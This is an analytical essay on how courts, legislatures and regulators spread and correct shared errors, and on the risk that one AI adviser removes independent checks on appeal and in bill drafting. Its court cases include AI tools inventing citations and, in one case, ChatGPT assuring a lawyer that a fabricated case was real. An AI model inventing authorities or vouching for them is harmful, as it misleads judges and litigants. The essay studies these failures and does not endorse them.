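- The tally of decisions. If nearly every court reaches the same answer, that answer may well be right. Amicus briefs can send a similar signal, especially when a group supports the side it would normally oppose.

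Waiting also harms people. In 1983 Justice Thurgood Marshall objected when the Court put off deciding a question about how prosecutors removed jurors. While the justices watched a few states experiment, he wrote, defendants in Mississippi and many other states had no remedy for what most of the Court thought might be a constitutional defect. Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat the timing as a trade-off. The Court learns from each new ruling, but conflict between circuits does harm until the Court steps in. It may never do so. *Resolving Circuit Splits* cites research suggesting that the Court resolves only about a third of these conflicts.

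Coenen and Davis suggest that once the Supreme Court has taken a case, it could ask the lower courts for their views on the question without making more people litigate it. The Court would get arguments and a count of the lower courts' views, but not evidence of how competing rules had worked.

### When courts follow one another

A tally of court decisions is useful only if the courts reached them separately. Bruhl gives an example in which lower-court judges are each right 60% of the time and ten out of fifteen favour one answer. Each vote for that answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. If the odds start even, the margin of five votes raises them to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% chance that the answer is right.

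Bruhl warns that courts are supposed to give weight to each other's decisions, so a large majority may only show that courts followed one another. Suppose ten judges favour an answer and five oppose it, but nine of the ten followed the first while the five decided independently. That leaves one independent judgment in favour and five against, and the majority's answer has only a 16% chance of being right.

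Courts can end up copying one another even if every judge is sensible. Suppose several courts rule in turn on the same question. Each court's own reading of the statute is right 60% of the time, and each can see how earlier courts ruled but not how carefully they reasoned. The first court follows its own reading. The second does too, since even if it disagrees with the first, there is only one reading on each side. If the first two agree, a third court that reads the statute differently is outnumbered two to one and has good reason to follow them. But it would have followed them either way, so its ruling gives the fourth court no new information. The fourth court is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every court after it.

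Economists call this an information cascade. In the example, the first two courts are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two courts start again. The courts therefore cascade to the wrong answer about 31% of the time (0.16/0.52). If eleven courts ruled separately, a majority would be wrong about 25% of the time. The cascade also looks more convincing, because after the first few rulings every court agrees, whether the answer is right or wrong.

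*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies a model of this kind to American appeals courts. Each court has some private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law, but later courts rely more on earlier rulings and less on their own information. The paper's example is a law that courts had upheld before the Supreme Court found a basic provision unconstitutional. In this model, a court errs if it mispredicts the Supreme Court, though the Supreme Court could itself be mistaken about the law.

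Cascades, in which courts merely follow earlier rulings, undermine the optimistic view that judges can arrive at efficient rules without central direction. Talley's *Precedential Cascades* recounts that some early economic writers on law held this view, comparing the process to how buyers and sellers arrive at prices. Prices are informative because each buyer adds what he knows, but courts in a cascade add no new information.

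Real courts have some protection against cascades. Judges publish their reasons, so a later court can see whether an earlier one worked through the statute or only cited another circuit. Ambition can also push judges to disagree with earlier decisions. *Careerist Judges* models judges who want a reputation for interpreting the law well, and concludes that they contradict earlier decisions too often. Cascades can also be fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch explain in a review of the research. If people realise that most of a crowd is only following, a little new evidence may be enough to reverse the crowd's choice.

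### Can a group learn more by sharing less?

Polanyi's puzzle-solvers need to see each other's work, but courts that see each other's rulings can copy the mistakes in them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this tension in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using computer simulations of scientists.

*Scientific Polarization* (2017) sets out the basic model. Scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. In each round, the scientists use the treatment they think is better, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs. A scientist who decides that A is better stops producing evidence about B.

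Suppose B is better and works 51% of the time. About a quarter of scientists who try it on 1,000 patients will still see it fail more often than it succeeds. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky early trials can lead the whole group to abandon B, and nobody will discover the mistake because nobody is still testing it. If each scientist hears from only two others, unlucky results spread more slowly and someone is likely to keep testing B. Zollman found that less connected groups were more reliable but took longer to reach the right conclusion.

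In later work he gave the example of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused them until 1954, when a study of more than a thousand patients reported finding none. The study was widely read, and it misled most researchers into dropping the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Other researchers have found limits to this effect. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) cites work by Rosenstock and colleagues showing that the effect appears only when the better theory is hard to identify, for example because there are few scientists or the theories differ only slightly. Similarly, in the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), only groups in which everyone was connected settled on the wrong answer, and only on the harder problems. But when a network split into unconnected parts, people in a part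 with the wrong answer never received the evidence that would have changed their minds.

Slow agreement can also harm outsiders. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* adds a propagandist who sends politicians misleading results while the scientists are still working. In some cases, the network that is best for the scientists is worse for the politicians because it gives the propagandist more time to mislead them.

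### An unacknowledged centre

A shared adviser can centralise a polycentric system without taking any legal power from its members. If twelve courts of appeals all take their reading of a statute from the same AI tool, the tool has in practice become a centre of decision-making, although no law gave it that role and its developer may be unaware of it.

If the courts of appeals all relied on one adviser, the Supreme Court could learn very little from their agreement, because it would reflect a single opinion. The Court has given weight to such agreement in the past. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), it considered whether a pretrial motion stops the clock under the Speedy Trial Act even if the motion does not actually delay the trial. Every other court of appeals had rejected the Sixth Circuit's answer, and the Supreme Court wrote that it was "impressed" by this unanimity.

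Agreement produced by a shared AI adviser would be harder to detect than an ordinary cascade, in which courts follow earlier decisions. A court that follows another circuit normally cites it, so a careful reader can give the later decision less weight as independent support. But judges need not mention an AI tool in their opinions, and twelve judges who start from the same AI answer may support it in different words.

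A shared error could also keep a case from reaching the Supreme Court. Narechania explains in *Certiorari, Universality, and a Patent Puzzle* that a circuit split is the most important factor in whether the Court reviews a case, and courts that all make the same mistake do not split. Patent law suggests a partial remedy. Nearly all patent appeals go to a single court, so the justices look for conflicts between patent law and other fields of law. They could do the same where a common AI adviser had removed disagreement between circuits, but this would help only if the mistaken reading conflicted with another field.

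A shared AI adviser would also weaken Coenen and Davis's main argument against percolation. They think the justices can get most of the same information from briefs and commentary, but lawyers and commentators may use the adviser too. Coenen and Davis acknowledge that a crowd could miss important ideas if everyone in it had the same outlook, and they count on opposing lawyers to prevent this. The adviser can write for either side, but it may miss the same argument when writing for each.

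Research on networks gives another reason for concern about a common AI adviser. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models people who want to conform and finds that their stated opinions are particularly uninformative when they are linked only to one central person. Officials do not feel the same social pressure to please a chatbot, but they may find it awkward to explain why they rejected its answer. An adviser that passed on everyone's results at once would also connect the whole group, which, judging by Zollman's model, would help with easy problems but be risky for hard ones.

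A common AI adviser may still be worth having. Suppose it cuts each dam inspector's failure rate from 10% to 5%, but misleads all of them at once in 1% of cases. A town with one inspector is much safer with the adviser, but a town with three independent inspectors is safer without it, because the chance that all three miss a crack rises from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred when they use it.

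Some benefits of having several authorities do not depend on where officials get their advice. A Nepalese farmer knows who opened a sluice gate last night, which an adviser would learn only if somebody reported it. Rival authorities also have reasons to look for each other's mistakes. The transport agency that wanted buses would have kept looking for faults in the rail plan even if both agencies had used the same model to forecast passenger numbers, though it might not have questioned the forecast.

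Courts that share an adviser also still hear from different people. Suppose the adviser tells every court that flying a camera drone more than 100 feet above the ground never invades privacy. In the first case, the drone flew over an empty field, and the rule seems sensible. In the second, a woman who lives on the twelfth floor sues because a drone hovered outside her bedroom window. She has a strong reason to argue that the rule is absurd, and the judge can see her point without an adviser.

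## What happens when many legislatures copy the same text?

Legislatures have long used template legislation, which is statutory text that one body writes for many legislatures to enact. It includes uniform acts, model codes and interest groups' model bills, and it is the closest precedent for an AI adviser that drafts bills for every state. Dozens of states have enacted the same mistake by copying a template, but sometimes one state has found a mistake and the others have then corrected it.

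### Uniform acts

The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, writes acts that it hopes every American state will pass in the same words. Each state appoints its own commissioners, all of them lawyers. For each act, the Commission picks a drafting committee and a reporter, usually a law professor, who writes the drafts. Banks, consumer groups and others the act would affect can send observers to argue with the committee. The full Commission then reviews the text section by section at two or more annual meetings before the states vote on it, each with one vote.

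The Commission publishes the finished act with comments that explain each section, but it cannot make the act law. Legislatures often change the act or ignore it. Smythe, in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*, reports that 34 of the 48 states adopted that act between 1906 and 1947. In 1999 the Commission approved an act on software licences over the objections of consumer groups, and only Virginia and Maryland passed it. A few other states passed laws to shield their residents from it.

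The Commission's biggest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which it wrote with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The code covers cheques, secured loans, sales of goods and much else. Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953. New York first asked its own Law Revision Commission to study the text, which reported after about three years that the code was not satisfactory as it stood. The drafters revised it heavily, and by 1968 every state except Louisiana had enacted it. The other states therefore benefited from New York's review. It helped that New York was the country's financial centre, since the drafters might have paid less attention to a state with a smaller economy.

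States that share a text also share its flaws. From 2001 nearly every state used a version of the code under which a lender that takes farm machinery as security has to file a notice under the borrower's name. The text did not specify which form of the name to use. One court in Kansas accepted a notice that listed a man named Michael as Mike. But in 2004 the tractor maker Deere lost its claim to two machines because its notice listed the borrower as "Terry" instead of the legal name, Terrance. Lenders in other states could see from these rulings that their own law had the same gap. In 2010 the code's sponsors published an amendment under which most lenders use the name on the borrower's driving licence, and most states had it in force by the end of 2013.

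An advantage of open copying is that states can learn of flaws in their statutes from each other's lawsuits. Suppose a statute has a flaw, and in any one state there is a 2% chance each year that a lawsuit will expose it. A state with its own text will take fifty years on average to discover the flaw. If fifty states have the same text, the chance that at least one of them exposes the flaw within a year is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The other states can then fix it, if they know they have it too.

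### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as proposals that states could borrow. By the mid-1980s more than thirty states had used it to rewrite their criminal law. It is best known for replacing a jumble of older terms for a guilty mind with four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

The code also contained moral judgments. Its drafters left out private homosexual acts between consenting adults, which were a crime in every state when they began work. Illinois dropped the offence in 1961, and about twenty states had followed by 1980. But the drafters also defined rape as a crime against a woman who was not the man's wife. They copied this mistaken exemption from English common law into a modern text, and many states kept it when they revised their codes. Campaigners then had to get it removed one state at a time. It took until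 1993 for every state to make it a crime, in at least some circumstances, for a man to rape his wife.

Critics of the code knew whom to argue with, because the Institute had published it under its own name and explained its reasons. But the Institute could correct only its own text. When it withdrew the code's section on the death penalty in 2009, that did not repeal any of the state laws that had drawn on it.

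### Model bills from interest groups

Legislators also copy statutes that no such body backs. The California trade law whose typing errors ten other states copied was a "fair trade" law, which let manufacturers set minimum shop prices for their goods. Twenty states in all followed it, either word for word or with minor changes (Walker 1969, *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*). A typing error is good evidence of copying because nobody makes one on purpose, whereas twenty states might have decided separately to let manufacturers set minimum prices.

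Once the mistake came to light, seventeen states copied the Arkansas version instead. That text came from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists, whose members wanted protection from cheaper rivals. So the states removed the typing errors by adopting the wording of a group that stood to gain from the policy. The policy lasted much longer than the errors. Congress did not withdraw the federal exemption that such laws depended on until 1975, after decades of complaints that the laws raised prices.

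But copying a law does not always mean copying the policy. Walker mentions that Oklahoma followed other states in creating a civil rights commission, then gave it an operating budget of $2,500. Anyone comparing results across states would have needed to look at budgets as well as statutes.

In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported on a two-year search for copied bills. A computer program compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all fifty states. It found at least 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that were almost entirely copies, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The copies were only about 1% of the bills examined, but the program missed any bill that took a model's idea and changed the wording.

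One of the models was the Asbestos Transparency Act, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which companies and mostly conservative state legislators produce model bills. It required people with a cancer caused by asbestos to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 passed it. The same lawyer testified for it as an expert at hearings in at least 13 states, and in several of them lawmakers did not know that he belonged to ALEC. Colorado still rejected the bill twice. One legislator there had asked why it needed such technical language and called it "a gift to defendants".

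The reporters interviewed more than fifty sponsors of copied bills. About half knew that they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty did not know where the text had come from or claimed to have written some of it, and five insisted that they had written all of it.

Some model bills have made it easier for soldiers to vote, but industry groups have also used them to remove policy differences between cities in the same state. After some cities banned plastic bags or raised the minimum wage, state legislatures passed copied bills that forbade cities to do so. Officials then had no city with a bag ban to compare with the others.

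Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that outside networks of interest groups, activists and donors are now mainly responsible for developing new policies and getting states to enact them. They reason that state legislators have little time, money or expertise, and are tempted to free-ride on other states' experiments.

In Iowa, for example, Republicans won full control of the state government in 2016 for the first time in nearly two decades, and soon passed a law that weakened public employees' unions. Much of the law came from an ALEC proposal. An affiliate of the State Policy Network, a national association of conservative think tanks, published briefing papers supporting it. The Iowa branch of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian campaign group, ran advertisements and pressed legislators to promise their votes in public.

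If Tyler and Gerken are right, the country has far fewer than fifty laboratories, and each is a network that tries its policies where it has allies rather than where the results would be most informative. But the networks oppose each other. Unions and liberal groups had strong reasons to look for faults in Iowa's law, so its critics did not depend on ALEC for their information.

### One rule for the world's banks

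Countries can copy a mistake from a shared text too. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, agreed on how much capital an international bank should hold to absorb losses. The agreement had no legal force, but more than a hundred countries eventually based their rules on it. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of its assets, with each asset weighted by risk. Most business loans counted in full, home loans at half their value, and the government bonds of rich countries not at all. To invest $100 million, a bank therefore needed $8 million of capital if it lent to businesses, $4 million if it lent to home buyers and none if it bought Greek government bonds. Under the 2004 version, it could need only $1.6 million to hold that amount of mortgage-backed securities with the best credit rating.

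The legal scholar Roberta Romano warned in 2014 that common rules like the Basel banking rules can make a worldwide crisis more likely. The Basel rules encouraged banks everywhere to follow similar strategies, so when the regulators turned out to have misjudged the risks, banks in many countries got into trouble together. She proposed letting countries depart from the rules if the other members reviewed the departure first and monitored its effects.

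One argument for common capital rules is that bank failures cross borders. Without a shared minimum, governments might compete to attract banks by letting them hold less capital, and neighbouring countries would share the losses when a bank collapsed. The Basel rules were also only a minimum. Canada required more capital and limited its banks' total borrowing whatever the risk weights, and none of its banks failed in 2008. Basel therefore did not force every country to make the same mistake, but most countries kept the common weights. Governments can also agree on how much capital banks need without agreeing on which assets are safe, and the worst misjudgments were about which assets were safe.

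### AI-drafted bills

In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written bills were swamping the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft legislation for members of the US House of Representatives. Politico spoke to eight current and former officials, according to Stan (2026) in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers take longer to repair an AI draft than to write the bill themselves. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* and Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* give similar accounts but rely on the same Politico article, so they don't confirm it.

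The errors are small but can matter a lot. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI would not know whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22% only $220. Some drafts cited the wrong statutes. Others, according to Engadget, defined "state" as only the fifty states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Congressional staff also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots occasionally invent bills. Anyone can catch an invented bill by looking it up, but the error in the definition of "state" may go unnoticed until someone in Washington, D.C. applies for the money.

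Nobody has counted how many bills contain such errors. Gizmodo cites a 72% rise in requests to the drafting office, a figure from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), which compares the first 60 days of the Congress that began in 2025 with the same period two years earlier. Burke, who heads the office, did not attribute the rise to AI. The number of House bills grew from 6,536 in the 2015–2016 Congress to 10,564 in the 2023–2024 Congress, but nearly four fifths of the increase came before 2023, when chatbots had only just become popular. Burke also describes a new "formatting only" service for people who don't want a legal review. It saves his lawyers time, but it could let an AI draft through without any of them checking its substance.

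Some evidence suggests that AI has changed little so far. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of the Politico article, notes that nobody has identified an entirely AI-written measure that reached a vote in either chamber. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker reports that his own study found members had widely adopted AI but proposed the same kinds of bills as before. He also found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive, even after he allowed for the speaker's ideology. If that is right, the models have a common slant that can affect what members say, though a speech matters less than a statute.

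The drafting process was also in decline before AI arrived. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax law for much of the post-war period, questioned congressional staff about their choices and the alternatives before he started drafting. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require a draft text before it considered a bill, and much of this questioning was lost. A staff member who asks a chatbot for a finished bill skips the questioning that remains. The post suggests that Congress could recover some of the old method by using AI in repeated exchanges with experts. An AI tool could also ask Hussey's questions if instructed to.

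How similar the drafts are will depend partly on how many tools legislators use. According to Roll Call (2026), Senate staff can choose between Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the three products may rely on fewer than three companies' models. The Senate was assessing the risks of about forty AI tools in April 2026, so staff may get more options.

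State legislators have also used AI to find laws to copy. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, asked AI tools how other states protect the personal data they hold. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that this led her to a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's. She took more care than a legislator who copies a lobbyist's bill unread, but legislators in forty other states who asked the same question might all arrive at the same California law. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, similarly worries that because models learn from existing laws, their drafts may conform to past practice even when lawmakers want to depart from it.

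In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, voted unanimously for an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. He said the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had told his colleagues earlier.

### Can anyone find and fix a shared mistake?

AI drafts differ from older templates in how easily people can find out where the text came from and correct it.

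| | Uniform act or model code | Interest group's model bill | AI-drafted bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible authorship | Named committee and reporter | Often only the sponsor | Usually only the sponsor |
| Stated reasons | Published comments | Briefing papers and chosen witnesses | An explanation if the user asks for one |
| Public debate | Open drafting meetings, then each legislature | Each legislature, often unaware of the source | Each legislature, often unaware of the source |
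| Traceable copies | Yes, by title and section | Often, by matching words | Difficult if the wording varies |
| A body that can issue a fix | The sponsors | The group, if it wants to | The developer, for future drafts only |

The Basel rules belong mostly in the first column. The Basel Committee published its proposals and invited comments. After the 2008 crisis, it raised the minimum capital requirement and added a limit on borrowing that does not depend on risk weights.

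An AI tool can explain a clause when someone asks, but its explanation may have little to do with how it chose the words. The comments on a uniform act are more useful to a judge because they record what the drafters meant to achieve. Legislators who adopt an AI tool's text can partly make up for the lack of such a record by working out their own reasons and writing them down.

The biggest loss is probably the ability to trace copies. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a public tool, built by the Center for Public Integrity, that lets a reporter enter wording from one bill and see whether it has appeared in other states. The Center's newsroom closed in 2025, and its *You elected them to write new laws* is now kept in another organisation's archive. Even a working version of the tool would miss many AI drafts. Two legislators who ask the same model for a bill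 on the same subject may get different sentences with the same loophole, and a program that matches words will treat them as unrelated. In the earlier example of fifty states with one hidden flaw, there would still be a 64% chance that a lawsuit exposed it somewhere within a year, but the other states would not know that they had it. If sponsors had to disclose their use of AI, those states would know which bills to check, but not what to look for.

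AI may also make this search easier. KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas legislator, gives a chatbot a bill's wording to find out which other states have similar language in their laws. He says the tools have given him false information, especially about court cases, so someone would have to check the results. But a state that found a loophole in its own statute could ask an AI tool to look for the same loophole in other states' laws, even if they were worded differently. Even the model that wrote the loophole might find it once someone had described it.

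## Can an appeal correct an error if both courts used the same AI?

A lawsuit can expose a flaw in a statute, but the judge who hears it can also make mistakes. The usual remedy is an appeal to a higher court, which can reverse the decision or send the case back. An appeal is of little use if the higher court makes the same mistake.

### How appeals find mistakes

Appeals courts wait for the losing party to complain rather than looking for errors themselves. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that this is a sensible way to choose cases, because losing parties often know whether the court got theirs wrong. Suppose an appeal costs $20,000 and winning it is worth $100,000. If the trial judge made a mistake, the appeal has a 60% chance of success and is worth $60,000 on average, so the loser will appeal. If the judge was right, the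 chance is only 10% and the appeal is worth $10,000, so the loser won't appeal. The higher court then spends its time on cases with mistakes, which may cost less than making every trial more careful.

Real litigants are less well informed than this, and some who were wronged cannot raise the $20,000. The arrangement also depends on wronged parties having a 60% chance of winning an appeal while others have only 10%. If an AI tool caused the trial judge's mistake and the appeals court uses the same tool, a wronged party's chance might also drop to 10%. She would then not appeal, so the higher court would never review the mistake.

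Most appeals courts have several judges consider each case. If each of three judges has a 40% chance of noticing a mistake, and they read the papers separately, the chance that at least one notices is 78% (1 − 0.6³). That judge can then point out the mistake to the other two. Some American panels already give up part of this advantage by having one judge's law clerk write a memo on the case for all three.

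How closely appeals judges examine a decision depends on the standard of review, the rule that sets how much they defer to the lower court. American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, which lawyers call de novo review. They normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. They also give trial judges latitude in running a trial, such as in deciding whether to allow another expert. Even when they find a mistake, they may let the result stand because they think the mistake made no difference to it.

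### How often do appeals work?

The number of mistakes that appeals correct is hard to measure, because someone first has to know which decisions were wrong. DNA tests have made this possible for a small group of criminal cases. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after their conviction. For 133 of them, he found written decisions by courts that had reviewed the conviction before the DNA results were known. Only 14% of these people had won a reversal. People who were convicted of similar crimes but had not been proven innocent won reversals about as often.

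Eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in about four fifths of the 200 cases. Few of the prisoners challenged the eyewitness evidence on appeal, and those who did nearly always lost. This fits the standard of review, under which appeals courts seldom second-guess a jury about which witness to believe.

Garrett's figure probably makes appeals look worse than they are. An innocent person who won an appeal and was acquitted at a second trial did not need a DNA test, so the study leaves out some successful appeals. It also mainly covers rape and murder cases in which the facts were disputed. Appeals courts presumably do better when a judge has misread a statute, because they can read the statute themselves.

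### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate the possible effect of a shared tool. Suppose trial judges make a mistake in 10% of cases, every mistake is appealed, and the appeals court catches 60% of them. That leaves 4% of cases wrongly decided. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from an AI tool that both courts use, and the appeals court catches only 10% of those but still catches 60% of the rest. That leaves 6.5% of cases wrongly decided.

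| | Wrong after trial | Share caught on appeal | Still wrong after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shared tool | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| With a shared tool: its own mistakes | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| With a shared tool: other mistakes | 5% | 60% | 2% |

With the shared tool, the appeals court catches 35% of all mistakes instead of 60%. As a result, 6.5% of cases remain wrongly decided, although trial judges make no more mistakes than before.

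The tool might still be worth having if it prevented mistakes at trial. If the appeals court kept catching 35% of trial mistakes, those mistakes would have to fall from 10% of cases to about 6.2% to bring uncorrected mistakes back to 4% of cases.

The appeals court could also stop using the tool, but that would not solve the problem if lawyers kept using it. Suppose the court would again catch 60% of the tool's mistakes, but half of the people harmed by those mistakes never appeal, because their lawyers ask the tool whether the judge was wrong and it finds no error. Then 5.5% of cases would remain wrongly decided.

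### Do both levels of court use the same tool?

Evidence about the use of AI in appeals courts is thin. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the Northwestern survey, in which most of the judges who replied had used AI in their work, but not often. The researchers contacted 502 randomly chosen federal judges, and 112 replied. Only six of those sat on courts of appeals, so the survey provides almost no evidence about what trial and appeals courts have in common in their use of AI. Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been more or less likely to reply than others.

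Legal research was the most common use of AI in the survey, reported by 30% of the judges. They preferred tools built for lawyers, such as those in the research services Westlaw and Lexis, to general chatbots. Trial and appeals judges have long searched the same legal databases, so they shared some blind spots before AI. But an ordinary search gives a judge a list of cases to read, while an AI research tool can also write an answer, and a busy judge may read only that.

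An appeals judge who never uses a chatbot may still work from a clerk's memo that a chatbot helped to write. About 24% of the judges surveyed had no official policy on AI for their chambers staff, and only about 20% formally prohibited staff from using AI.

Learned Hand, the program that drafts rulings and research memos for judges, is a more direct test because both trial and appeal courts use it. The Michigan Supreme Court uses it on applications for permission to appeal. In California, trial courts use it. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judges, their research attorneys and seven attorneys at the Riverside County court are trying it. So neither state is known to use the program at both levels. Learned Hand's chief executive says that courts in several other states use it too, and one of those states may already use it at both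 levels.

According to CalMatters, the program combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models may catch some of each other's mistakes, but probably fewer than three separate advisers would, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Combining them also makes it harder for another court to find a tool that shares none of these models. A California appeals court that bought Microsoft's Copilot instead might still get its answers from an OpenAI model. Learned Hand says it tests its program for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters wrote about it in May 2026.

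The Los Angeles pilot may not have affected anyone's case yet. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the judges test the program on motions they have already decided, though the contract also allows its use in live cases. Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026) adds that the program links everything it produces to documents in the case file. These links will help a judge check what a summary includes, but will be less useful for finding what it omits.

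The contract also covers two kinds of criminal motion on which the court has not yet let the program advise. Some ask the judge to exclude evidence from a trial, and others ask the court to reexamine a conviction. If Learned Hand advised on both, it could advise on a decision to admit evidence and again when the prisoner challenged that decision, even if the case never reached an appeals court.

Michigan's use deserves more attention because a court that refuses permission to appeal often gives almost no reasons. Suppose a tool misses an error in a lower court's ruling and describes the application as routine. If the justices then refuse to hear the appeal, the ruling stands, and the refusal gives outsiders nothing to check.

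### When judges cite cases that don't exist

Most of the AI errors that appeals courts have dealt with so far are invented facts and citations. The best-known American example began in July 2025, when Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that were not parties to the case, quoted four phrases that were not in the statute, and cited statements by four people who did not appear in the record.

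The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order. The replacement still cited a nonexistent 1974 ruling about schools in Norfolk, Virginia. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog mostly by law professors, repeated a news report of this on 30 July. Wingate nevertheless relied on the replacement order in August, when he issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law.

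In October 2025 Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft, which the court had then issued by mistake. According to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), he said that a second clerk now reviews every draft and that the staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. These checks should stop another invented case, but they will do less about a real case that the tool wrongly left out.

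The state appealed the injunction to the federal court of appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. At the hearing, more than a year after the blog post, the judges learned that the Norfolk case was fictitious. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, reports that one of them asked whether they could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court set the injunction aside and ordered the trial court to give the case to another judge.

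The appeal corrected the errors, though slowly. It worked because the appeals judges could compare Wingate's orders with the list of parties, the text of the statute and the published reports of earlier cases, none of which came from Perplexity. The court left the constitutionality of the Mississippi law to the new judge, so the teachers and students challenging it may still win. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that they also had several weeks to ask the Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

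A judge can also sign an AI tool's mistakes without using AI. American trial judges often ask one side's lawyer to write the order, and this has repeatedly caused trouble in Georgia. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a decision of the state's court of appeals, describes a wife who asked the trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of it. The court refused, in an order that relied on nonexistent cases supplied by the husband's lawyer. According to Freed (2025), he cited more of them on appeal. The wife's lawyer noticed the fake cases (FindLaw), and the appeals court ordered a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer.

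The Georgia Supreme Court dealt with a more serious case in May 2026. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor drafted most of the order refusing it and included cases that did not exist or did not support her point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent* (2026) quotes the court telling the trial court to issue a new order without those cases. The trial court may still refuse a new trial and cite real cases instead. A month later the state's court of appeals partly set aside another order that a lawyer had drafted for a judge, in a dispute about race discrimination in schools. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the court thought it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors.

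In a California dispute over visits to a dog called Kyra, the appeals court knew that two cases cited in the trial court's order were fictitious but still upheld the order. The ex-wife's lawyer had cited one of them to the trial court. The ex-husband's lawyer did not object at the time, and included both cases in the order he drafted for the court. He objected only on appeal, which the appeals court held was too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

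Rules like this give lawyers a reason to raise problems while the trial judge can still fix them. But if both sides' lawyers and the judge all use the same AI tool, they might not notice its mistake until the appeal, when the rule can prevent the appeals court from correcting it.

When the ex-husband's lawyer finally challenged the two cases, the ex-wife's lawyer insisted they were real and supplied a date and further references for one of them. A chatbot may give the same kind of reassurance. In a New York case that became famous in 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it said yes. He could have checked in a legal database.

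### When the reasoning is slanted

A slant in a tool's reasoning is much harder to detect than an invented citation. Suppose a statute gives a dismissed worker "a reasonable time" to complain, and courts have disagreed about how long that is. An AI tool was trained on more writing by employers' lawyers than by workers' lawyers, and it usually concludes that sixty days is too long. It cites five real rulings that support this conclusion and omits five that contradict it. A trial judge checks the citations, finds them accurate and rules against the worker. The appeal judges decide the question afresh because it is one of law, but they use the same tool, and it gives them the same five rulings.

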